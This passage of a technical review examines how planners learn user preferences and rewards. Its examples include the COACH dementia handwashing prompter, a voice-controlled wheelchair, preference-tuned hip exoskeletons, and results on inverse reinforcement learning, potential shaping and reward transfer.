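Researchers who study self-adaptive systems, a field that overlaps with autonomic computing, now try to obtain preferences from what users say and do. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways of using language models for this. In one system it describes, PlanCollabNL, a person working with a robot can say "I have back pain today". A language model turns the remark into numerical costs for that person's tasks, and a planner uses the costs to divide the work. Other systems translate spoken or written constraints into cost functions that a planner minimises.

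This removes much of the burden of writing a reward, but the reward still needs a value for p. Suppose a caregiver tells the handwashing device, "She hates being nagged." A language model could reasonably infer that p is high, but the remark is consistent with both 1.1 and 1.4, and policy B is better than policy A only when p is below 1.25. The model would have to guess whether the caregiver's preferences put p above or below that threshold. It would be safer to treat the remark as evidence for high values of p, then ask the caregiver to compare A with B.

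Li and colleagues identify a similar gap. They conclude that language models can infer constraints, utility functions and user profiles from ordinary language or past actions, but that research has not yet dealt properly with conflicts between objectives such as cost and efficiency. Those conflicts are central to self-adaptation. The work on preferences that they review dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may well translate remarks more accurately, but even these can't infer a trade-off that the user has neither stated nor shown in their behaviour.

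According to the review, a language model may also give different outputs for the same input. An operator could then express the same wish twice and get two different utility functions. A planner could include this variation in its response model, alongside the operator's own errors, but it would first need to measure the variation.

Some of the work in the review involved users but did not measure how accurate the inferred preferences were. In a study with 11 participants, user profiles written by a language model were virtually indistinguishable from profiles written by people, and of similar quality. This shows that the profiles were believable, but not that a system following them would make the choices a particular user wanted. Another project groups users by their clicks while a system is running and has a language model revise hand-written profiles to match. This allows for changing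 preferences, but clicks depend on what the system offered as well as on what users prefer.

Li and colleagues also describe a method for deciding when a person should correct a language model's intermediate steps. It weighs the benefit of the correction against its cost, which is similar to calculating the expected value of information. A system could use the same approach to decide when to check an inferred utility with its user and when to proceed without checking.

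Contracts don't cover every preference that a self-adaptive system may need. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) considers a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights give better data but disturb wildlife and intrude on the privacy of people nearby. Aviation law rules out some flight paths but leaves many others, and conservation agencies, residents and operators may disagree about which to use. Their views may also change with the season or location. The paper proposes that designers specify how the drone will collect, update and apply these preferences during operation, instead of fixing them in advance.

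Part of this proposal fits the methods for uncertain rewards. The law restricts the drone's policies, and the unresolved preferences define a set of possible rewards over the remaining policies. Changing preferences are harder to accommodate. If residents accept flights in winter but object in summer, the planner can include the season in the state and learn a reward for each. If residents simply change their minds, the planner has to give old answers less weight or discard them.

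In the data-centre model, Boutilier and colleagues combine the managers' preferences by adding up their utilities, because each utility measures a contribution to the same business. Autili and colleagues argue that values such as privacy, fairness and sustainability often have no common measure, and that a system should negotiate between the people affected without reducing everything to a single utility function. They describe their paper as a research agenda and don't offer a working method or an experiment.

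Their objection is serious for the drone, since residents and conservationists have no shared revenue to maximise. But the drone still has to choose a flight path, and every path gives up some privacy for some data. A negotiated agreement would settle that trade-off only for the cases it covers. For each new case, someone would have to reopen the negotiation or infer from earlier agreements how much privacy the parties would give up, which would again require estimating their trade-offs.

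## Assistive devices as a test domain

To estimate how much a person with dementia minds a reminder, the designers of an assistive device have to ask someone, watch someone or guess, whereas a workload manager can look up the value of a fast response in a contract. Researchers have tried all three methods on devices that guide handwashing, take spoken commands from wheelchair users or help people walk.

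### How COACH works

The device behind the handwashing example is COACH, the Cognitive Orthosis for Assisting aCtivities in the Home. A camera on the ceiling films the sink, and tracking software finds the hands and the towel by their colour. A second program uses their positions to estimate probabilities, such as the probability that the person has used the soap. A policy computed in advance then gives the best action for those probabilities, which may be to wait, play a recorded prompt or call a caregiver. The mildest prompt asks the person by name whether they can turn the water on. A stronger one tells them to try turning the silver knobs, and the strongest adds a video of the step, filmed from the person's viewpoint.

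The decision model is a POMDP because the camera's readings contain errors and don't show the person's state of mind. *People, Sensors, Decisions* (Hoey, Monk and Mihailidis) describes a version with 207,360 states, defined by variables that include the person's awareness, responsiveness to prompts and overall level of dementia.

Boger, Poupart and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia*, used a simulation to test what modelling this uncertainty adds. The sensors were wrong a quarter of the time, and each person had either high or low responsiveness. Over 60 steps, the POMDP policy earned 100.1 on average, compared with 95.6 for an MDP policy that treated the most likely state as certain. With perfect sensing the MDP policy would have earned 134.2, so better sensors might have helped more than the better planner did. The POMDP policy also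 waited longer before repeating a prompt to someone who seemed slow to respond, while the MDP policy repeated it and risked annoying them.

### Costs set by hand

In Boger and colleagues' model, a finished wash earns a reward of 300, and each step earns 3 the first time the person completes it. A prompt carries a penalty of 4, 5 or 7, depending on how detailed it is, though their 2006 paper gives the mildest prompt a penalty of 3. They based these numbers partly on brief conversations with caregivers and earlier trials with patients, and they say the rewards still need fine-tuning.

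The hand-set reward values strongly favour prompting. Ignoring discounting and the small rewards for steps, a mild prompt is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a finished wash by at least 1.3 percentage points, and the most detailed prompt is worthwhile at 2.3 points. On the scale of the small example, p would be between 0.13 and 0.23, far below the 1.25 at which never prompting becomes better than policy B. A caregiver might agree, but Boger and colleagues don't report asking anyone about the trade-off in this form.

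Caregivers did judge the resulting behaviour. An actor with long experience of dementia patients played the person at the sink. In some trials a professional caregiver prompted him in her own way, and in others she read out prompts that the MDP policy had selected. Thirty other professional caregivers, who neither knew nor suspected that a computer was involved, then watched six of the recordings, three of each kind. As a group, they rated the human strategy higher on all five criteria, including timing, level of detail and overall effectiveness. The MDP policy got the higher average rating in 28 of the 150 combinations of rater and criterion.

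The raters' comments would be hard to turn into reward values. Some raters wanted positive feedback and a friendlier voice, and others wanted someone to check the water temperature before the person put their hands in. The model had no actions for these behaviors, so adjusting its existing reward terms could not have produced them, and elicitation restricted to those terms would have missed the requests.

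Boger and colleagues observe that caregivers who can't put numbers on these costs often "recognize a good policy when they see it." They planned to have caregivers criticise policies, then revise the reward until the best policy agreed with the criticism. Recordings of a wash would make policies much easier to judge.

### The trials with patients

An early version of COACH used hand-written rules instead of an MDP. Boger and colleagues report that, in trials, ten people with moderate-to-severe dementia completed about 25 per cent more steps without a caregiver's help when the device was on.

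Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues tested the POMDP version of COACH with six people in a long-term care home in Toronto (*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing*, 2008). Each person washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. Two phases without COACH alternated with two phases with it, each lasting ten washes, so that every participant served as their own comparison. In the phases without COACH, a caregiver prompted the person as she normally would. In the phases with COACH, she waited in the hallway and came in if the device called her or she was worried about the person.

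With COACH on, the participants with moderate dementia completed 11 per cent more steps without a caregiver's help and needed 60 per cent fewer interactions with the caregiver. According to Medical Xpress' *Computerized carer lessens dementia load* (2008), four of these five people did not depend on the caregiver while using the device. The fifth consistently failed to use soap, even after the correct prompts. Raters judged 78 per cent of the device's actions clinically correct.

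Individual results varied widely around the averages. Mihailidis and colleagues report that interactions per wash fell from 4.10 to 1.33 for one participant, but only from 2.05 to 1.94 for another. The most impaired participant went from 0.38 independent steps out of five to 1.33, which they list as a 250 per cent gain, yet still needed more than 15 interactions per wash, as many as before. Another participant already managed 4.95 steps without the device and so had almost no room to improve.

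The study counted a step as "independent" if no human caregiver had helped, whether or not COACH had prompted. The results show that a machine can take over much of the prompting, which helps a tired caregiver, but not that people needed fewer prompts in total or preferred a recorded voice to a human one.

There is little wider evidence. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a systematic review of research on dementia, found three articles on handwashing. One was this six-person study. Another tested prompts with eight people and found that video with sound worked better than sound alone.

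The trial also did not test the reward function. Every participant used a device whose rewards the designers had chosen, and nobody compared those rewards with ones that a caregiver or patient would have chosen. A device with different rewards might have prompted less and worked as well, or called for help sooner when the soap prompts kept failing.

### The 2011 elicitation experiment

Regan and Boutilier studied how to obtain the rewards, using a model similar to COACH. They simulated the answers, so no patient or caregiver took part.

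The model covers a general task of 14 steps. At each moment the device can do nothing, give one of five increasingly intrusive prompts, or call a caregiver. The state records how many steps the person has finished, how long the current step has taken, and whether a prompt has already failed at this step. Stronger prompts are more likely to move the person on, but a long delay or an earlier failure lowers the chance. The reward is a sum:

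r = goal + progress + delay + prompt.

Finishing the task earns a large reward, and reaching the next step earns a small one. Delays and prompts subtract from the total. Because the reward is a sum of these terms, the planner had to learn only 12 numbers for a model with 3,012 state-action pairs.

The planner in the experiment asked bound queries, using a simpler version of the current-solution rule that ignores the current policy's closest rival. In the small example, the current policy is B, which never calls anyone, so the planner would ask whether p is at least 0.75. That happens to be a better first question than the one about c that the original rule picked. But if the caregiver says yes, the device switches to A, which neither prompts nor calls. Both scores are then zero, so the rule selects no further query, although A could still lose 1.5. The planner in the experiment could mix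 policies, which makes stopping early like this less likely.

The planner worked from a list of fewer than 5 per cent of the nondominated policies so that it could compute minimax regret within a second and keep the wait between questions short. The list stayed fixed in one condition, and in the other the planner updated it during the ten seconds allowed for each answer.

| Result | Fixed list | List updated during elicitation |
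|---|---|---|
| Queries to reach 20 per cent of initial regret | about 35 | about 12 |
| Regret after about 40 queries | stalls near 18 per cent | still falling |
| Queries to find the optimal policy | never finds it | about 60 |

The percentages are upper bounds that include possible error from the incomplete list of policies. When the list is fixed, part of the bound may come from missing policies, and answers about p or c cannot add them. The chosen policy may therefore have been losing less than the 18 per cent at which the bound stalled, but the planner could not guarantee a smaller loss. With a stricter tolerance, it would have kept asking questions without lowering the bound.

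A caregiver could plausibly answer twelve queries, one for each unknown reward, while setting up a device. Sixty is less realistic because, after five halvings per reward, the caregiver would have to distinguish values of p that differ by only about 0.05.

The method might also be too slow for the device that patients used. Adding a policy to the list means solving the model for a new reward, and Boger and colleagues needed 64 minutes to solve their MDP and 42.7 hours to solve their POMDP approximately. Computers are much faster now, but ten seconds would still be a demanding limit for a model of that size. The patient trials show that a prompting device can help some people under one set of costs, while the elicitation experiment shows that a planner can find good costs quickly when the answers are perfect and the model is small.

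### A wheelchair that learns when to ask

*A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces* (Atrash and Pineau, 2009) studies a wheelchair that takes spoken commands. The chair's speech recogniser often gets commands wrong, so after each command the chair must choose whether to act, ask the user to repeat the command, or ask for a missing detail. The hidden state of its POMDP is the action the user wants, one of 25 such as moving forward one metre. Atrash and Pineau treated the rewards for right and wrong actions as known, but the chair had to learn the rewards for three kinds of question: a general request to repeat, a specific question that suits the command, and a specific question that doesn't.

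Asking people to rate hypothetical situations gives unreliable answers, they argue, so their chair instead asks which action it should take now. A person they call the oracle answers, and the chair carries out the action. The chair's uncertainty about each reward has the form of a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown values between 0 and 1, which two counts α₁ and α₀ describe. The mean is α₁ / (α₀ + α₁). The method draws 20 complete reward functions from these distributions and computes a policy for each. If the policy for a sampled reward function would have chosen the oracle's action, the counts change as follows:

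α₁ ← α₁ + λ b(s) p

α₀ ← α₀ + λ b(s) (1 − p).

Here b(s) is the current probability of state s, λ is a learning rate, and p is the sampled reward for that state and action (elsewhere, p is the cost of a prompt). Each sample that agrees with the oracle therefore shifts the distribution towards its own values. A sample that disagrees does not change the counts, so the procedure is simpler than a full Bayesian update. Every 1,000 steps the method replaces the three least likely samples with new ones.

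Seven people supplied the spoken commands. Each worked through 20 to 25 tasks from a wheelchair skills test, which produced 263 recorded phrases. But the preferences were simulated, and the answers to the learning questions came from a reference model with known rewards, which provided the correct action at every step.

Agreement with the reference model rose over 50,000 iterations, but the learned policies still matched its action in fewer than about one step in six. Atrash and Pineau blame the small amount of data and an uninformative prior. Agreement is also a harsh measure, because it counts a mismatch when the reference model would ask for a detail and the learned policy asks for a repeat, even if the user hardly notices the difference. Measuring the value lost would have been more informative.

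Using the wheelchair's user as the oracle raises a deeper problem, because the method assumes that the oracle has the same uncertainty as the chair. Users know what they said, so they want the chair to carry out a command such as "move forward", never to ask them to repeat it. To teach the chair when a question is worthwhile, they would have to imagine hearing their own command through a bad microphone. A human operator who hears only the audio the chair receives could teach this more naturally. Atrash and Pineau allow either the user or an operator to be the oracle, and an operator was always present during training with their chair.

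### Exoskeletons: comparing settings by feel

A hip exoskeleton is a motorised frame worn around the waist and thighs. Its motors push the legs forwards and backwards in time with each stride, and people differ in when and how hard they like to be pushed. Few wearers could choose the timing and force from a list of values, but they can try two settings and say which felt better.

Most of this research tunes a few parameters and does not plan over many steps. The unknown function gives a value to each combination of settings, and the method looks for the combination with the highest value. The method does not model how today's setting affects tomorrow's walking, so it has no occupancy frequencies and no policy in the MDP sense. These studies can therefore test only the response models and question-selection rules.

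*Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) cites two 2020 papers by Tucker and colleagues, which used the Atalante exoskeleton, as earlier examples of preference learning. Their methods included duelling bandits, which repeatedly compare two options and learn from which one the user prefers, and coactive learning, in which the user can also suggest an improvement.

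In their own study, Ramella and colleagues described each pattern of assistance by six numbers, three for each direction of push: the peak force, when in the stride it occurs, and how long the push takes to build up. They generated 40 random patterns per person. Eight healthy adults walked on a treadmill for 20 seconds with one pattern, five seconds without help and 20 seconds with another, then said which they preferred. After each of 12 such comparisons, the program updated a probability distribution over the weights in a linear reward,

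R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₆f₆,

using the same response model as for trajectories, and chose the next pair.

This reward cannot represent a preference for a middle value, because the sign of w₁ determines whether more or less of f₁ is always better. The best pattern in the full range would therefore have every setting at a limit. The program's recommendations could still fall in the middle because it picked from a finite batch. All eight people ended with the backward push peaking close to the earliest time on offer, and they might have preferred it even earlier.

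Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, used a more flexible model. They represent the wearer's liking for a pattern x by an unknown smooth function f(x) with a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate m(x) and an uncertainty c(x) for every pattern. The probability that the wearer prefers x₀ to x₁ is

Φ( (f(x₀) − f(x₁)) / (√2 σ) ),

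where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the amount of noise in the wearer's judgement. The curve is close to the logistic one in earlier sections. Because f can have a peak anywhere, "just right" is a possible answer.

To pick each of the next two patterns, the program maximises

m(x) + √β · c(x).

The first term favours patterns that the wearer probably likes, and the second favours patterns whose value is still uncertain. The algorithm uses a larger β for one pattern than for the other, so each comparison pairs a more exploratory choice with a safer one. It also draws most of its candidates from the region that has done well so far. If the wearer has no preference, the algorithm counts one vote for each pattern, which doesn't change the estimate but still reduces the uncertainty.

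| | Ramella and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 healthy adults | 5 able-bodied adults |
| Settings tuned | 6 | 6 |
| Comparisons per person | 12 | 20 at each of three speeds |
| Later check | Preferred pattern against an altered copy | Preferred pattern against a random one |
| Outcome | Mostly consistent, but failed for four people when the build-up times changed | Preferred pattern chosen 90.7 per cent of the time |

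The 90.7 per cent may be higher partly because it comes from the easier check. A random pattern may be wrong in several ways at once, whereas an altered copy of the preferred pattern is close to it and so harder to distinguish. Liu and colleagues found that participants chose the optimised pattern less often when the random one resembled it. Guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement.

Ramella and colleagues suggest that the four failures in the earlier study occurred because people notice the size and timing of the peak more than how the force builds up to it. If so, the build-up times have little effect on the reward, and getting them wrong does the wearer little harm. A planner that stopped asking about them would save effort without losing much.

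### Comfort and measured benefit

The device setting a user prefers may not be the one that helps them most. Researchers used to tune exoskeletons mainly to reduce the energy a person uses to walk, which they can estimate from breathing. Liu and colleagues argue that this measure leaves out comfort, balance and fatigue, all of which influence which setting a person prefers.

Their preferred patterns lowered the wearer's metabolic rate by 14.5 to 15.4 per cent at three treadmill speeds, compared with wearing the exoskeleton switched off. But a switched-off exoskeleton adds 3.8 kilograms without helping the wearer. Compared with not wearing it, the saving was 8.6 to 13.0 per cent on the treadmill and 4.5 per cent on an 800-metre outdoor walk. Only two or three people took part in these tests, so the percentages could easily change in a larger group.

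The two goals seem roughly aligned. In one study, random patterns produced peak muscle activity about 19 to 23 per cent higher than preferred ones, averaged over two wearers. Ramella and colleagues found that people chose patterns in which the motors resisted their movement less. But neither study compared a preferred pattern with one tuned to save the most energy, so the results don't show how much benefit a wearer gives up for comfort.

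It seems reasonable to choose a device's settings by the user's preference when a healthy person is out for a walk. But in rehabilitation, the patient's own effort may be part of the treatment, and the device could provide too much assistance at the most comfortable setting. Liu and colleagues propose combining the patient's feedback with a clinician's evaluation, but they don't test a way to do this.

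In COACH, Hoey and colleagues penalize detailed prompts more heavily because they make people feel less independent, but someone with severe dementia may not respond to less detailed ones. The main results of the patient trial are counts of completed steps and caregiver interactions, which would not show whether a person who finished every wash hated being told what to do.

### When patient and caregiver differ

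In the exoskeleton studies, the person who answers the preference questions also feels the result, but in dementia care these may be different people. At the Toronto care home, substitute decision makers consented on the participants' behalf, and the caregiver whom the device was supposed to relieve worked for the study.

Hoey and colleagues describe three parties: the client who needs help, the carer who controls the technology, and the device. They say that end users must specify the rewards, typically through preference elicitation. Mihailidis and colleagues wanted their system, COACH, to work without explicit input from the client or carer, since people with Alzheimer's disease cannot reasonably be expected to press buttons and carers are already overworked. The two positions are compatible if someone answers questions once, during setup, and the device then runs without further input.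 COACH had no such setup stage, and Hoey and colleagues list its ability to be customised as "none".

Suppose the device did ask, and both the patient and the caregiver could answer. The patient hates prompts and doesn't mind calls, so p is 1.4 and c is 3. The caregiver sees little harm in prompts but has other people to look after, so p is 0.2 and c is 9.

| Policy | Value to the patient | Value to the caregiver |
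|---|---|---|
| A, no help | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| B, prompts | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| C, call | 7 | 1 |

The patient wants C and the caregiver wants B. If the planner averages their values with equal weight, it picks B, the patient's least favourite. It would pick C and call someone only if the patient's values had more than about 79 per cent of the weight. Minimax regret also picks B, because the largest regret under B is 1.8, for the patient, while under C it is 6.6, for the caregiver. Both calculations assume that a finished wash is worth 10 to each of them, which neither person's answers can establish.

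A planner that used only the caregiver's answers would not detect the conflict. It would set p to 0.2 and report a low regret. Asking the same caregiver more questions would only confirm the figure, because the mistake is about whose preference the answers describe. The device should therefore make clear whether it is asking "How much would she mind another prompt?" or "Which would you rather have?" The caregiver can answer the first question from knowing her well and the second from their own workload. It would make sense to use the first kind of question for p and the second for c, then leave the balance between the two people as an explicit choice.

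Some evidence about p could come from the patient's behaviour, since a person who can't answer questions can still push the soap away or become upset. COACH instead uses behaviour to estimate responsiveness. If someone ignores a prompt, the model lowers that estimate, which changes its prediction of what the next prompt will achieve. But the person may have ignored the prompt because they didn't understand it, or because they understood it and resented it. A more detailed prompt could help in the first case but would make things worse in the second, and the two are hard to distinguish with a camera that tracks only hands and a towel.

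### Fatigue and changing preferences

Every comparison in the exoskeleton studies requires walking. The 12 comparisons in the 2025 study take at least nine minutes on the treadmill. In the 2026 study, a session at one speed lasted about 20 minutes, including the check at the end, and each person did three sessions. Liu and colleagues gave participants a five-minute break for every 15 minutes of walking and kept each day under two hours. They note that older people and patients would tire sooner. All 13 participants in the two studies were healthy, and the average ages were 27 and 25.

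Fatigue can make answers careless, and it can also change the preference during the session, since someone with tired legs may prefer a stronger push. The response models in both studies assume a fixed preference with random errors, so they would treat a steady drift as noise. Shorter trials reduce fatigue and make it easier to remember the first option while walking with the second, which is one of Ramella and colleagues' reasons for using 20 seconds. But a pattern that feels odd in such a short trial might feel natural after an hour.

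Practice could therefore change the answers too. Ramella and colleagues gave all participants ten minutes with a standard pattern beforehand, and Liu and colleagues recruited people who already knew the device. Both teams checked the learned preferences in later comparisons, but neither reports a check after weeks of use. Their agreement figures show that a preference lasted through a session, but a wearer might want a different setting after a month of using the exoskeleton at home.

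For someone with dementia, ability is likely to change more than preferences. Hoey and colleagues point out that needs change as Alzheimer's disease progresses. A planner with a separate reward can adapt to some of these changes without asking anything. Suppose p is 0.5 and c is 5, so that B is worth 7 and is the best policy. If the disease lowers the chance of a finished wash to 0.2 without help and 0.4 with prompts, A is worth 2, B is worth 3 and C is still worth 5. The device should now call the caregiver, although nobody's preferences have changed. It only needs to update its transition probabilities, which it can estimate by watching.

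The exoskeleton programs have no such separation. They learn directly how much a person likes each pattern, which depends on the person's gait and strength as well as what they want from the device. When a wearer grows stronger or weaker, the old comparisons may no longer apply, and the program cannot determine which still do.

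## What carries over from one domain to another

When someone's dementia gets worse, a planner that keeps the reward separate from the transition probabilities can replan with the same reward parameters, p and c. Designers would like to reuse more than that. A reward learned with one device might work for the next, one person's answers might mean another person has to answer fewer questions, and a method that needs few questions in a data centre might also need few at the sink.

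### Reusing a reward learned from behaviour

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents the traditional case for reusing a reward rather than a policy. Even a slight change in the environment, such as noisier transitions, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward stays valid and at most needs extending to new states. This is true of the person's actual reward, but a planner that watches behaviour learns only which rewards would explain it, and those rewards can imply different policies for a new task.

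Suppose a caregiver helps at the sink in person and acts as policy B would. This shows that p is at most 1.25 and c is at least 2 + 2p. A manufacturer then offers a new device with which people finish 90 per cent of washes but hear five prompts on average, so its value is 9 − 5p. If nobody is free to answer calls and the old device is gone, the alternative is policy A, which never prompts and is worth 5.5. The new device is better only if p is below 0.7.

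The old behaviour does not show whether the new device is the better choice. If c is high enough, a caregiver with p = 0.5 and one with p = 1 would both have acted as B does, but the new device is worth 6.5 to the first and 4 to the second. If all points in the original rectangle were equally likely, watching the caregiver would raise the probability that the new device is better from 47 per cent to 60 per cent. If the caregiver never makes mistakes, watching a hundred more washes at the same sink would add nothing, because every wash would show the same choice. One bound query, asking whether p is at least 0.7, would show which choice is better.

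A caregiver's mistakes help distinguish between possible values of p. With β = 1, the caregiver chooses B over A 82 per cent of the time if p is 0.5 and 62 per cent of the time if p is 1, so a long record of choices would show which value is correct. This works only because the reward has a fixed form with few unknown numbers. If every state and action can have its own reward, many different rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, and even an endless record could not distinguish them.

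### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Ng, Harada and Russell described the main reason in 1999. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping. It gives the planner extra reward for reaching a state with high potential and takes that reward back when the planner leaves. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because it changes every policy's value by the same amount. When the extra terms are weighted by f(s, a) and summed, the constraint on occupancy frequencies makes the potentials of later states cancel, leaving −Σ β(s)Φ(s), where β(s) is the probability of starting in s.

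Suppose a prompt at the sink reduces the reward by 0.5 and gets a stuck person moving again 90 per cent of the time, while waiting works 30 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the "moving again" state has a potential of 2, every other state has a potential of zero, and γ is 0.95. The person spends only one step in the "moving again" state before finishing or getting stuck again.

| Situation | True reward | Shaped reward |
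|---|---|---|
| Prompt a person who is stuck | −0.5 | 1.21 |
| Wait while the person is stuck | 0 | 0.57 |
| Any action once the person is moving again | r | r − 2 |

Both rewards rank all policies identically for this person, but not for someone who gets moving again 30 per cent of the time whether or not the device prompts. Under the true reward, the planner waits, because a prompt reduces the reward by 0.5 and doesn't make the person more likely to move. The planner prompts under the shaped reward, because a prompt still earns 0.64 more than waiting.

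The shaped reward resembles the answers of a caregiver who credits a prompt with the progress it brings, but shaping later subtracts the same benefit. The error therefore stays hidden until the prompts stop working.

In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) summarise theoretical results on this ambiguity. They consider an expert who gets a small bonus for varying their choices, so that better actions are more likely but none is certain. Cao and colleagues (2021) and Skalse and colleagues (2023) showed that such an expert's complete policy identifies the reward up to potential shaping, which leaves one free number for every state. To guarantee good behaviour under any transition probabilities, the learner has to know the reward up to a single constant.

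*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a broader negative result for rewards that can also depend on the next state. Many models of behaviour depend on such rewards only through their average over possible next states, so they cannot guarantee that a learned reward leads to the right policy once the transition probabilities change. For example, if a prompt works half the time, a reward of 4 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 0 for success and 4 for failure. For a person with whom prompts work 90 per cent of the time, the averages are 3.6 and 0.4. Models that are unaffected by potential shaping also cannot guarantee transfer to a different discount factor, because the amounts that shaping adds and subtracts cancel only at the original γ.

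These theorems rule out a guarantee when the reward may take any form, but a learned reward can still work in some new settings. Restricting the form can remove the ambiguity, for example by making the reward depend only on the state. The handwashing reward has a similar restriction, since waiting always adds zero and every prompt subtracts the same amount p. The shaped reward in the table breaks both rules, so a planner that assumed this additive form would exclude it. The observed behaviour could not rule it out, so the result depends on the assumption being correct.

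A learner may need suitable environment dynamics to recover even a reward that depends only on the state. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives a condition on the original environment's dynamics for recovering a reward that transfers. It uses Fu and colleagues' idea of a disentangled reward, which has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every transition model in a given set.

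### Watching the same person in several settings

A planner can also remove the ambiguity by observing how the caregiver acts on the same reward under different conditions. Suppose the caregiver also looks after a second resident, who finishes 55 per cent of washes without help and 69 per cent with two prompts. Prompting this resident is worth 6.9 − 2p, which is more than 5.5 only if p is below 0.7. The new device is the better choice if the caregiver prompts both residents, but not if they prompt only the first. Observing more washes with the first resident alone could not settle this.

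*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how quickly a learner can identify the part of a reward that carries over between tasks. It divides the reward into this lasting part, such as a driver's courtesy to pedestrians, and a known part specific to the current task, such as parking. When the learner may design the tasks, it lets the person choose in every state between staying there and moving to a reference state worth zero, and it adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the person stays, the lasting reward plus the bonus or penalty is at least zero. By adjusting these amounts after each demonstration, the learner halves the range of possible lasting rewards for every state at once. With rewards between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

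No caregiver will ever face such a neat set of tasks. Amin and colleagues also let the tasks arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The agent acts on its best guess, and the person demonstrates only when the guess loses more than a tolerance ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and acts on the reward at its centre, so each mistake lets it discard half of the ellipsoid. It then fits a new, smaller ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown weights, the proof allows at most

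2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes. For ε = 0.1, this is about 48 with two unknown weights and about 1,500 with twelve. The true number may be much lower, but Amin and colleagues prove that in the worst case it must grow at least in proportion to d.

The agent may never identify the reward. If the same task keeps recurring, it can copy the first demonstration each time without losing anything. Its uncertainty matters only when it faces a task where the rewards it hasn't ruled out have different best actions, as with the five-prompt device.

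Changing the incentives is another way to create a new setting. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) describes a method in which an interested party, such as an employer, attaches limited extra rewards to states and observes how a person's behaviour changes. Suppose a caregiver never prompts, so p is at least 1.25, but starts acting as B does when paid a bonus worth 0.1 per prompt. Then p is at most 1.35. Zhang and Parkes prefer this to direct questions because the interested party cannot make people answer intrusive ones. In their simulations, with up to 20 states and five actions, a few rounds were generally enough to find the best incentives. They assume that the person responds to the current bonus without considering future ones. A caregiver who expected the bonus to rise might continue not prompting, and the planner would then overestimate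 p.

How different do the settings have to be? For an unrestricted reward, two environments with transition matrices P⁰ and P¹ identify it up to a constant exactly when

rank [ E − γP⁰, E − γP¹ ] = 2|S| − 1,

where E copies each state's potential to all of its actions and |S| is the number of states. Each environment has its own family of shaping terms, with one free number per state. The condition holds when the two families have only constant rewards in common.

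Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the rank test is too easy to pass when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. In their counterexample, an expert earns a reward of 1 for each step spent in the better of two states. Actions have no effect in one environment, and in the other a single action has a slight effect. The pair passes the test no matter how slight that effect is. But because the expert can barely influence the state, its behaviour is also nearly optimal for the opposite reward. A learner that adopted the opposite reward and moved to an environment where actions control the state would lose about 4.8 in value.

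They therefore replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how far apart the two families of shaping terms are. If the angles are large enough, a reward that explains both experts well also works approximately under any transition probabilities. A single expert is enough for small changes in the transition probabilities. In care, this favours watching the caregiver with two residents who respond very differently to prompts rather than two who respond similarly.

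The learner can also choose the environments in which it observes demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a fixed list of environments, such as a robotics lab with objects of different mass and friction. The method first requests demonstrations from each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then measures how much a small change in the reward would change the best policy in each environment. It requests the next demonstrations in the environment whose best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations revealed least about.

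The loss from using the learned reward in any listed environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, however long the list is. In environments outside the list, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees. In experiments, the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations required by rival methods. The theory is less practical for the opening phase, where the information required grows with the fourth power of the task's length, but Villin and colleagues found that a much shorter phase worked well. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are.

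All these methods assume that the same reward underlies every demonstration, which may well be false when there are two residents. If p stands for the resident's annoyance, a caregiver who prompts only one of them may know that the other hates being prompted. The planner would instead infer a single value of p between 0.7 and 1.25, which may fit neither resident.

### Borrowing answers from other people and conditions

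A planner that assumes people have different preferences can still use one person's answers to learn about another. Multi-task preference learning treats each person as a separate but related task, so earlier users' answers influence the starting beliefs about the next user. In 2010, Birlutiu, Groot and Heskes applied this method to adjusting hearing aids.

Suppose records from other homes show that 80 per cent of caregivers have p = 0.5 and 20 per cent have p = 1.5. A new caregiver with β = 1 says that they prefer A to B. A device that starts from equal probabilities would switch to A after this answer, but one that starts from the records still gives p = 0.5 a probability of 54 per cent and keeps B. If the caregiver is typical and answered by mistake, using the records prevents a wrong switch. If the caregiver is unusual and does have p = 1.5, they have to give the same answer three times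 in a row before the device switches.

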